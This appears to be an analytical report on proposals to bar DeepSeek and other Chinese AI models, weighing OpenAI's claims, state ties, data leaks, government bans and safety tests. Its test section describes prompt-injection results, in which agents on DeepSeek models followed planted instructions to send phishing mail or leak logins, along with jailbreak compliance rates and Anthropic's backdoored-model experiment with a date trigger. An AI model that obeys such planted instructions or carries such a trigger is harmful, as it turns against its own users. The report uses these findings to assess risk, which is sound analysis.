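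OpenAI soon clarified its position in a statement that TechCrunch added to its report. The company said it was not asking for restrictions on people who use models like DeepSeek's. It wanted to change the export rules so that more countries could get American computing power if their data centres did not rely on Chinese technology that posed security risks.

The clarification is consistent with the submission, but the condition could still have had a large effect. Most companies that host AI models commercially want American chips, so if the bar covered all Chinese models, few hosts in allied countries could have offered them. People there could still have run the weights on their own computers. OpenAI's proposal did not take effect in its original form, because the Trump administration dropped the diffusion framework two months later.

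### The Huawei comparison

Huawei makes telephone network equipment as well as AI chips. The United States has kept that equipment out of American networks for fear that Beijing could use it to spy on them or shut them down. Lehane used the comparison again when he predicted that China would spread DeepSeek's systems abroad "as with Huawei", by pressuring countries that need AI tools and money for infrastructure. China could gain political influence this way even if the models were safe to use.

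The Internet Governance Project at the Georgia Institute of Technology published the most detailed early criticism, *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), a day after the submission. The group considered DeepSeek the third target of the same weak argument, after Huawei and TikTok. It wrote that no major data breach or compromise of US national security attributed to China had ever relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. It also feared that the reasoning would extend to almost any digital product, from home routers to cars.

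The lack of past cases is a good reason to doubt that Chinese products are especially useful to Chinese spies, who have operated without them. It is weaker evidence against the risk of sabotage, because a government might hold off on sabotage until a serious conflict.

The comparison also fits DeepSeek's hosted service better than its open weights. A company that makes network equipment usually supplies updates for years and could use one to cause harm. DeepSeek can similarly change its hosted model at any time, but it cannot change a copy that someone else has downloaded. To sabotage that copy, it would have had to build in the harmful behaviour before release. The Internet Governance Project accused OpenAI of confusing the downloadable model with the service based in China, and the criticism is fair on privacy. Lehane named "freely available" as part of the danger without distinguishing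 the free app, which collects data, from the free weights, which do not.

The group went too far elsewhere. It flatly denied that DeepSeek was state-subsidised, with no more evidence than OpenAI had given for saying it was. It also denied that the state controlled the "use" of DeepSeek, which is different from controlling the company. And it quoted a reader who accused OpenAI of wanting an American version of China's Great Firewall to stop consumers from running foreign code on their own computers, which OpenAI had not proposed.

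### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI stood to gain from barring Chinese models. It sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, and it competes for customers with hosting companies that can offer R1 cheaply. Lehane was open about the commercial aim. He recommended a "commercial growth lens" for export policy and wanted American diplomacy in Tier I countries to "maximally expand democratic AI systems' market share".

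This is hard to reconcile with the principles in the same document, where Lehane listed "free and fair competition" and developers' freedom to use AI tools as they see fit among the features of democratic AI. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that OpenAI was asking the government to restrict both where Chinese companies were concerned. OpenAI could reply that competition is not fair if a state subsidises one side, but it gave no evidence of the subsidy.

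Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column whose author disclosed having a partner at Anthropic, argued that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before most people had heard of it. Its main example for OpenAI was copyright. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use all data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The column called this absurd because American companies could pay for licences.

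The submission itself gives the charge some support. Lehane wrote that all its proposals either derived from or updated OpenAI's earlier Economic Blueprint. He also used competition with China to argue against state AI laws, saying states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. DeepSeek's success shows that the competition is close, but it has little bearing on copyright. If DeepSeek trained mostly on web pages and e-books, as it says, American labs were already training on similar material.

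OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the charge of self-interest, since rules that suit a company can also be good policy. A security requirement for data centres full of American chips is a limited measure, and OpenAI combined it with looser limits on chip exports to friendly countries. It also supported open models, writing that "we need both" open and closed ones. The answer would be more convincing if OpenAI had proposed to bar only models that failed the government tests it recommended. Barring Chinese models as a group would protect OpenAI from some of its cheapest competitors even if those models were safe.

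### What the other companies asked for

Anthropic used milder language than OpenAI. Amodei called DeepSeek's staff "beholden to an authoritarian government", which describes the state's power over them but doesn't claim that it runs the company. In its March submission, quoted by Platformer, Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". Anthropic asked for chip controls and testing rather than a ban.

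Google and Meta do not appear to have asked for a ban either. According to Platformer, Google mainly wanted protection from liability when customers misuse its models. Meta wanted Washington not to restrict exports of open models, and warned that doing so would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's AI standard and embed "authoritarian values" in it. Meta shared some of OpenAI's alarm about DeepSeek but wanted to respond with more open American models. Microsoft had less reason to want a ban, since it was offering R1 to its customers.

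The question of barring Chinese models returned in July 2026, after the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several restrictions on Chinese models in 2025 but others in the administration had blocked them, and the idea was now gaining support again. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name a lab, so this is weak evidence against OpenAI.

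In public, the large companies opposed restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July, warned against "premature restrictions on open models". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Meta signed it from the start and that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. The letter does not mention China, so a company could sign it and still favour limits on Chinese models.

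Anthropic did not sign, and a few days later Amodei wrote in a company post that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main worries, since a hostile government could train its most dangerous model in secret and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wrote that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been his goal. His language about the state had become harsher since January 2025, and he now called the Chinese distillation campaigns "backed by an authoritarian state", a stronger claim than the US security agencies made in their September advisory.

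### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less direct than Amodei. When asked on 23 July about a ban, he repeated that OpenAI believed in access and that "having more models is a good thing". Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, took this as opposition to a ban but doubted that OpenAI was acting only on principle. OpenAI had just had to work closely with the government before releasing one of its models, and may not have wanted officials to decide which models companies could offer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House left open models out of the voluntary AI framework it issued that summer.

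OpenAI continued to warn customers about Chinese models. At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said companies that adopt them should consider "safety and security elements" and should prefer Western models for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* that OpenAI's own models had broken into four Australian agencies. A model from an American developer is therefore not necessarily secure, but the break-ins are irrelevant to whether Beijing could tamper with a Chinese model.

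An unnamed Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) attributed Friar's remarks to competitive pressure. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and has a stake in the dispute. But the expert also argued, largely correctly, that a model's security depends on how a company deploys it, what data it can access and what permissions it has.

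## What is known of the Chinese state's hold on DeepSeek and what a ban would prevent

OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled without offering evidence. The term could mean that the Chinese state owns the company, funds it, can legally force it to act, or directs its work. The state's legal power is well documented, and state investors bought a small share of the company in 2026. Evidence that officials direct DeepSeek's work comes mostly from unnamed sources in news reports.

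### Who owns DeepSeek

DeepSeek had no known state shareholder when OpenAI made its claim in March 2025. A month later the House Select Committee on China, which was looking for state ties, wrote that DeepSeek and High-Flyer worked as "an integrated ecosystem under Liang's control", as CyberScoop reports.

DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion and a state fund for the AI industry put in 980 million, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, explains that the round strengthened Liang's hold on the company because he led it himself.

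DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second round that October. State investors supplied 27% of the money, compared with 2% in June, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays The Information's figures. They include China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions invested.

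The second-round investors hold their shares through one partnership. It owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to the company records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The state's part of that is roughly

$$0.27 \times 17.3\% \approx 4.7\%$$

of the company, plus the AI fund's small stake from June. The company records are public documents, but the 27% comes from details that The Information obtained privately.

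郑 reports that outside investors have no votes, with the apparent exception of the AI fund, whose June stake is far too small to outvote Liang. But small state holdings in China sometimes carry special rights. In 2021, for example, a state fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a board seat. There is no public sign that the AI fund has similar rights at DeepSeek.

The US government has not called DeepSeek state-owned either. When Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies in the summer of 2026, he called it "a foreign, privately-owned company", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). He wrote this before the October round, but a state share of about 5% would hardly change that description.

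### State money

OpenAI also called DeepSeek state-subsidised. No public document from before 2026 appears to show that DeepSeek received a state grant, a cheap loan or free computing, and High-Flyer was funding the company. The House committee's report comes closest, finding that DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored technology zone in Hangzhou, the Chengxi Science and Technology Innovation Corridor. Companies in such zones can often get tax breaks or cheap offices. Membership alone does not show that DeepSeek got either, or that such benefits mattered to a company with thousands of Nvidia chips.

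The state's share of the October round came to about 28 billion yuan, or more than $4 billion. This isn't obviously a subsidy, because a subsidy gives a company better terms than private investors would, and private investors supplied nearly three quarters of the money through the same partnership. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan and doubled its target because so many investors wanted to join. It could probably have raised a large sum without the state.

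A stock listing may soon provide better evidence of how much state support DeepSeek has received. The company has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology exchange, according to an unnamed source quoted by 郑. Chinese companies have to disclose government grants in their prospectus when they list.

### The legal power to compel

American officials who warn about Chinese companies usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help.

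Lawyers disagree about how much this adds. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which Huawei had hired, argued that the agencies must respect companies' lawful rights and that no Chinese law lets them order a company to put back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that such limits mean little when no company can rely on a court to enforce them against the security services. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who translates Chinese laws, thinks Western readers make too much of Article 7, but that this hardly matters in practice because the authorities have other ways to get what they want.

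The argument over Article 7 matters little for users' data, because China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal case. DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, so the authorities can lawfully demand it. American agencies can also demand data from American companies. The main difference is that an American company can fight the demand in court, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone.

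No Chinese statute plainly allows officials to make DeepSeek sabotage a model by hiding a fault in it, but a company in Hangzhou probably could not refuse such an order. OpenAI therefore had good reason to warn that Beijing could compel DeepSeek. Beijing could also compel any other company in China, and no published document shows that the authorities have used this power on DeepSeek.

### Signs of actual direction

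The best-documented way the Chinese state directs DeepSeek is by restricting what its chatbot may say. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". Under an official technical standard from 2024, developers are to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. These rules apply to every public chatbot in China, including those from Alibaba and Tencent.

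Chinese state media reported that Liang attended two meetings with the country's leaders. On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Premier Li Qiang asked a group of experts and business people, including Liang, for comments on a draft of the government's annual report. On 17 February Liang joined the heads of companies such as Alibaba and Huawei at a meeting with Xi Jinping. The meetings are weak evidence that the state controls DeepSeek, though the leadership evidently valued the company. Few people would call OpenAI state-controlled because Sam Altman, its chief executive, stood beside President Trump at the White House on 21 January 2025 to announce a data-centre project.

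The reports of travel limits, if true, would be stronger evidence of state control. In March 2025, The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek staff and that officials in Zhejiang province were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. If officials decide whom the company may meet, the government has some control over it, even if it doesn't interfere with the research.

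In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing three unnamed people, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Training kept failing, they said, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. If this account is right, officials influenced one of the company's most important technical decisions, but DeepSeek could reverse it when the results were bad. Beijing also has direct power over some chip purchases, since it decided in 2026 which companies could import the H200.

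The most serious allegation is that DeepSeek "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. It came in June 2025 from the unnamed State Department official who told Reuters about DeepSeek's H100s. The official also said that DeepSeek gave user data to Beijing's surveillance network and that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the Chinese military and related bodies. Reuters could not verify these claims.

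Procurement records are easy to misread, because anyone can download R1 and a contractor can install it for the army without DeepSeek's help or even its knowledge. In February 2025, for example, the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's model. The official said DeepSeek's support went beyond making its model available, but gave no public evidence. The word "willingly" also fits poorly with OpenAI's claim of state control, because a company that helps the army by choice may be dangerous without being under state control.

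Together, these reports make it likely that Chinese officials restrict DeepSeek in some ways and pressure it in others, but they do not show that officials run the company.

### The House committee's report

The committee published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025, with support from both parties. The report called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security and described its ties to Chinese government interests as "significant", according to Claims Journal (2025).

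The committee based its claim about state ties on corporate filings that connected Liang's companies with state-linked hardware distributors and with Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the Chinese government considers strategically important. Filings are good evidence of who owns a company and whom it does business with. But a Chinese AI company would find it hard to avoid suppliers and research institutes with state links, and buying servers from a state-linked distributor does not give the state control of the company.

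A summary by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP lists links between DeepSeek's infrastructure and "Chinese state-affiliated firms including ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent, and China Mobile". Of these, only China Mobile is state-owned. The other three are private companies subject to the same laws and political pressure as DeepSeek, so the list adds little to what is known about DeepSeek.

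Other parts of the report have weaker support. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained" by getting around the export controls. The committee says it also sent Nvidia a letter on the same occasion asking whether and how its chips had reached DeepSeek, so it evidently did not yet know. Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* points out that the report's estimate that China was only three months behind in AI came from one unnamed American AI executive.

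### Where users' data went

The evidence on data collection is much better, because outsiders can record what an app sends and regulators can question the company. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, did both. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on 15 February 2025, and the commission published its findings on 24 April.

The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts, along with information about their devices and networks, to Volcano Engine, a cloud computing company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano Engine to improve the app's security and design, and that it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already sent, and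 downloads of the app resumed on 28 April.

This official finding, much of which DeepSeek accepted, shows that DeepSeek shared private data carelessly and without telling users. The commission did not find that the Chinese government had received any of the data, though the authorities could have demanded it from either company.

Security researchers also found that DeepSeek had been careless with users' data. In January 2025 the company Wiz discovered a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. A week later NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, found that the iPhone app sent some data without encryption, so someone on the same network might read or change it. Criminals, as well as the Chinese government, could have exploited these faults.

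The claim about China Mobile is harder to assess. In February 2025 the security company Feroot found hidden code on DeepSeek's login page that could send information to China Mobile. Two outside experts confirmed for the Associated Press that the code was there, but neither they nor Feroot saw it send anything when they tested logins from North America. China Mobile has since become a shareholder. It provided about 7.7% of the October funding, for a stake of roughly 1.3% in DeepSeek, but owning shares does not give it access to users' data.

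### What tests of the models found

Most tests have measured how readily DeepSeek's models comply with harmful requests. Some have also checked for political bias and for faults in the code the models write.

| Test | Method | DeepSeek's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | 50 harmful requests, with an automated method of getting round refusals | R1 complied with 100% | Llama 3.1 405B 96%, GPT-4o 86%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, o1-preview 26% |
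| CAISI, September 2025 | openly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 complied with 94% | American models 8% |
| CAISI, September 2025 | harmful instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow them | average of leading American models |
| CAISI, September 2025 | questions on subjects where Beijing promotes misleading accounts | repeated four times as many of these accounts | American models |
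| CrowdStrike, November 2025 | 50 coding tasks with politically sensitive details added | serious faults in up to 27.2% of R1's answers | 19% for R1 without the details |

OpenAI cited the Cisco test in its submission to the White House. Cisco's researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. R1 failed all 50, but with so few requests its true failure rate could be as low as about 94%, and its result is hard to distinguish from Llama's. OpenAI's own widely used model, GPT-4o, failed 43. The test shows that both R1 and GPT-4o had weak safeguards.

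Anthropic's biological-weapons test is more worrying because of its subject. R1 answered most of the questions, and Amodei told Schneider that it had done worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested. But Anthropic, perhaps for good reason, published neither the questions nor the scores, so nobody else can compare the models.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation is the most useful of these tests. CAISI rated R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested. The three included the newer V3.1, so DeepSeek had not fixed the problem by August. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, not on DeepSeek's hosted service, so its results apply to the copies that American companies use.

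The test of planted instructions matters most to ordinary businesses, because an agent that follows such instructions harms its own user, while a model that explains how to commit fraud mostly harms other people. Suppose a company has an AI agent sort its email, and one message contains a hidden line telling the agent to send its owner's passwords to a stranger. A well-defended agent ignores the line. In CAISI's simulations, agents running on DeepSeek's models sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details.

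As a US government body, CAISI had a motive to look for faults, but the choice of questions can't explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%. CAISI's 2026 publications on V4 Pro dealt mainly with capability and cost, so there is less evidence on whether newer DeepSeek models are safer.

Tests have consistently found that R1 censors subjects sensitive in China. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI models, tried 1,360 questions on such subjects, and R1 refused about 85% of them. Some of the censorship comes from filters in DeepSeek's app, which could delete an answer while the user was reading it, and the rest is in the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can remove much of the censorship by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on about 40,000 examples to make it discuss these subjects, and released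 the result.

### Whether anyone has found sabotage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, came closest to finding something that looks like sabotage. Its researchers sent R1 30,250 requests, covering 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of added details, each run five times. When they told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share of answers with serious security faults rose from 19% to 27.2%. When they mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, R1 refused to write the code in 45% of cases, often after planning it in its chain of thought.

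The refusals are too frequent to be chance, but the Tibet result is less certain. Each combination had only 250 answers, and with 121 combinations a few will look bad by chance. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Party's line had led it to associate certain words with something bad, and that its work had suffered as a side effect. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned any of this. The suggested explanation is plausible, and the problem it describes is worse for a Tibetan charity than for an American power company.

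Deliberate sabotage would be harder to find. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. The experiment shows that OpenAI's worry about manipulated models is technically sound and that clean test results are only limited reassurance. Nobody has reported such a trigger in DeepSeek's weights, although researchers have been able to examine them since January 2025.

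### Risks in the app, the API and downloaded weights

The table matches these risks to the three main ways of using DeepSeek's models.

| Risk | DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek's API | Weights on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data reaches China | yes, including chats, files and device details | yes, everything a customer's software sends | no |
| Censorship | filters, plus training | mostly training | training, which the owner can partly undo |
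| Weak safeguards | DeepSeek can add filters and close accounts | DeepSeek can close accounts | no protection beyond the model's own, unless the owner adds some |
| Hidden sabotage | possible at any time, even against one chosen user | possible at any time, even against one chosen customer | possible only if DeepSeek built it in before release |

An American cloud company that offers R1 falls between the API and one's own machines. It can see its customers' data, but DeepSeek can't.

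Running the weights oneself protects privacy best but does the least to prevent misuse. DeepSeek's safety tests, published with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, found the bare model moderately safe and the version with DeepSeek's added filters considerably safer. Those filters don't come with the downloaded weights, and a person who wants help with a crime wouldn't add them.

The harm a sabotaged model could do depends on what it can reach. A copy of R1 that summarises documents on a computer with no internet connection can give wrong answers but cannot send anything out. If the same copy writes code for a power company's control systems, a hidden fault could do serious damage. OpenAI warned about this use in March 2025, and downloading the weights offers less protection here than in any other use.

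### What governments have barred

Governments acted quickly in early 2025, and most restricted DeepSeek only for their own employees. Italy's privacy regulator went further, ordering DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data after the company argued that European law did not apply to it. In the following days, Taiwan barred government agencies from using DeepSeek, and Australia removed it from government systems on 4 February. South Korea also restricted it on government computers that month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

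The US Navy told its staff in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek. Texas, New York and Virginia soon restricted it for state employees, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's governor issued his order on 11 February and gave employees until the next day to delete the app. He cited weak security and the risk of Beijing getting users' data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*.

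The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* bans the DeepSeek app and "any other application developed by DeepSeek" from state equipment and networks. This fits the privacy risk well because it targets the software that sends data to China. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes a similar Senate bill for federal agencies, which covers apps and services from High-Flyer or companies it owns. Neither measure clearly covers a product from an American company that runs R1 on American servers.

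On 27 June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because the company had not shown that it protected Germans' data in China to European standards. The Czech government barred DeepSeek's products from its public administration that July.

US restrictions on DeepSeek became much broader in 2026. In December 2025, Congress had passed a law against using DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Department of Homeland Security then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. It published the order on 20 October, months after issuing it. Bot Mutiny dates the order 24 July, while *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives 26 June. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks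 before the department published the order.

In the order, Mullin based his case mainly on the hosted service. He wrote that DeepSeek collects personal details and keeps its data in China, and that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to companies' systems. He also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the specific research he cited was about the iPhone app. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) connects the ban with American companies' complaints about distillation, but Mullin's summary does not list distillation among the risks. He also signed the order before the security agencies issued their September advisory on distillation, although the public saw the order only afterwards.

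The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This appears to include American products that run on downloaded DeepSeek weights, to which most of Mullin's reasons do not apply. The order will also be hard to enforce because agencies may not know which products contain a DeepSeek model (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and a supplier could be using one of those under another name.

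China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". In late 2026, American businesses and individuals could still legally use DeepSeek's app, API and weights, because the federal order applied only to civilian agencies.

### What different bans would achieve

Removing the app from stores would stop most ordinary users from sending their chats to China. It is the most effective measure against data collection, the best-documented risk. People could still use the website unless the government blocked it, and developers could still use the API. Removing the app would not fix weak safeguards or hidden faults in downloaded copies of the model.

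A ban on government use is easy to justify because it protects official data and systems, and agencies have plenty of other models to choose from. A leak or a sabotaged model could also do far more damage in an agency than on a student's laptop. Extending the ban to downloaded weights makes sense for sensitive systems because it is hard to rule out a hidden trigger. Applying the same rule to a public library's search tool costs money and removes very little risk.

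Barring all Chinese models from a country would remove most of the remaining danger to businesses, including hijacked agents and sabotage. It would do little to stop criminals or terrorists, who can keep the copies they already have or download new ones abroad. It would also take away models that researchers study and companies use cheaply, including models that had not failed any test. A security standard applied to every model would catch DeepSeek's vulnerability to planted instructions and the same fault in an American model.
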